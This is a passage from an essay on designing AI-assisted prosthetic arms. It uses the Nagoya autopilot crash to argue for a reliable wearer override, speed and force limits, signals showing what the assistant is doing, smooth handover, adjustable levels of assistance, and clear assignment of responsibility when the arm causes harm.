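Embodiment might also help. *Breathe with Me* (2025), a study of robots that move in time with signals from a person's body, found that this synchrony could strengthen the feeling of owning the robot. It also proposes, but does not show, that assistance can increase the sense of agency when people experience the robot's actions as their own.

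A strong sense of agency does not prove that a person is in control. People who take credit for a machine's help may overestimate what they can do without it, and split-brain patients confidently explain actions whose cause they don't know. A designer who maximized only this feeling could produce an arm that hides its interventions from the user. The crew at Nagoya might have been better off if they had felt more strongly that the autopilot was flying the aircraft.

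### Requirements for a shared arm

The wearer needs an override that always works the same way. The Nagoya crew used an action that would have disconnected the autopilot at a greater height, but at their height it made matters worse. Co-contraction would be a poor override for an arm that also uses it to select the next joint. A button the other hand can reach would be better, with a second method for people who can't use that hand. Once the wearer uses the override, the arm should hold its position and keep its grip until they give a new command. The assistant can still question an ordinary command, as a guide dog would, but it should not question the override.

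Limits on force and speed give the wearer time to use the override. In the Nagoya crash, the stabilizer had moved so far that the elevator could no longer counteract it. The current US rule forbids an autopilot from causing dangerous deviations from the flight path, assuming the pilot begins to correct them within a reasonable time. For a prosthetic wrist, if a tilt of 10 degrees is harmless and the wearer takes 0.66 seconds to react, the assistant should turn the wrist no faster than about 15 degrees a second. Catching a slipping cup requires a faster response, so the designer has to limit grip force instead of speed.

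The arm also has to show what the assistant is doing. The US rule requires a display of the autopilot's current mode, and the position of a switch is not enough. This requirement is relevant to Nagoya, where the mode differed from what the crew intended. A wearer who is looking at the table needs a signal they can feel or hear, such as one vibration when the assistant takes over a joint and another when it gives it back. Constant signals would be tiring, but the wearer could ask for more detail. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations on demand improved operators' trust and performance more than a fixed sequence of explanations. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* warns that frequent overrides without a clear reason can frustrate users and erode their trust.

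Handover should not cause a jolt. In 1996, the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 pulled back on the control column and disconnected the autopilot during a descent. The aircraft pitched up with a force of 2.3 times gravity, and the movements that followed injured four people. A wearer could face a similar jolt if they tensed the biceps hard against the assistant and then suddenly regained control of the elbow. If that contraction commands 60 degrees a second, the elbow turns 30 degrees in half a second. Raising the speed steadily from zero over that half second would reduce the movement to 15 degrees. Liang's robot avoids a different kind of jolt by moving the operator's leader arm together with the assisted arm, so the two are aligned when the operator takes over again. The override should stop the arm immediately, and the gradual start should apply only to the next movement.

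Finally, the wearer should be able to change how much help they get. The studies by Gopinath, Kim and Bhattacharjee all suggest that people may not want the setting that gives the best performance. Collier's participants could usually notice a difference of 20 percentage points in the robot's share, but not one of 10, so six settings from none to full would probably be enough. Since few people adjusted the dial during a task, a prosthesis could store settings for different activities, such as eating and carrying. The starting values should be chosen carefully because many people will leave them unchanged. No setting should disable the override or raise the force limit above a safe level.

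### Who is answerable

When a person and a machine move one limb together, the person may not know which of them caused a movement. In *Towards Understanding the Design of Intertwined Human-computer Integrations*, Mueller, Semertzidis and colleagues (2023) describe systems in which users often cannot tell the two contributions apart. They regard this as a feature that designers can use, but it becomes a problem when the arm harms someone else, for example by spilling hot coffee on them.

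*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* argues that keeping a person in the lead preserves accountability. This is reasonable if the person can understand what the machine is doing and stop it. Otherwise, calling them the director only determines who gets blamed. The first officer at Nagoya was flying the aircraft, but he had no warning that the stabilizer was moving and could not disconnect the autopilot by pushing on the control column.

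The assistant can't be answerable in the ordinary sense because it can't pay compensation, so responsibility has to fall on the people who built it, set it up, approved it or used it. Mirsky notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as machines gain more freedom to override their users, and wants human developers to keep control of the thresholds at which a machine may do so. That also makes the developers responsible for those thresholds.

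A record of both partners' commands would make many conflicts between them easier to reconstruct. Investigators were able to reconstruct the conflict at Nagoya because the flight recorder had stored the positions of the elevator and the stabilizer separately. A prosthetic arm could store the muscle signals, the command it inferred from them, the assistant's command and each partner's share of control. An engineer could then calculate what the arm would have done under either partner alone.

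If the wearer's command alone would have spilled the coffee, and the software read it correctly, the wearer is about as responsible as anyone who spills coffee. If the assistant's command alone would have spilled it, the manufacturer and whoever authorized that kind of action may be responsible. Sometimes neither command would have caused harm alone, but the rule that combined them did, as when a blend of two safe swerves steers a wheelchair into a pillar. The designer chose that rule and could have tested it with conflicting commands, so the designer should normally be responsible for the result.

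Other people may share the responsibility. A prosthetist may have set the assistant's share too high, or a wearer may have ignored a clear warning. A manufacturer that knows of a dangerous fault has to do more than offer an optional update, as the Japanese investigators' criticism of Airbus and the aviation authority shows. Their report explains the causes of a crash and does not decide legal liability, but it is a useful model because it covers more than the actions of the last person who touched the controls.

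Responsibility for harm is even harder to assign when the arm learns, because the wearer's approval may have helped teach it the harmful movement. The manufacturer still decided what the arm could learn and how far its behaviour could change. To trace the cause, an investigator would need a record of the commands and the policy the arm was using at the time. That record would also reveal a lot about the wearer's daily life, so the wearer should control who can read it.
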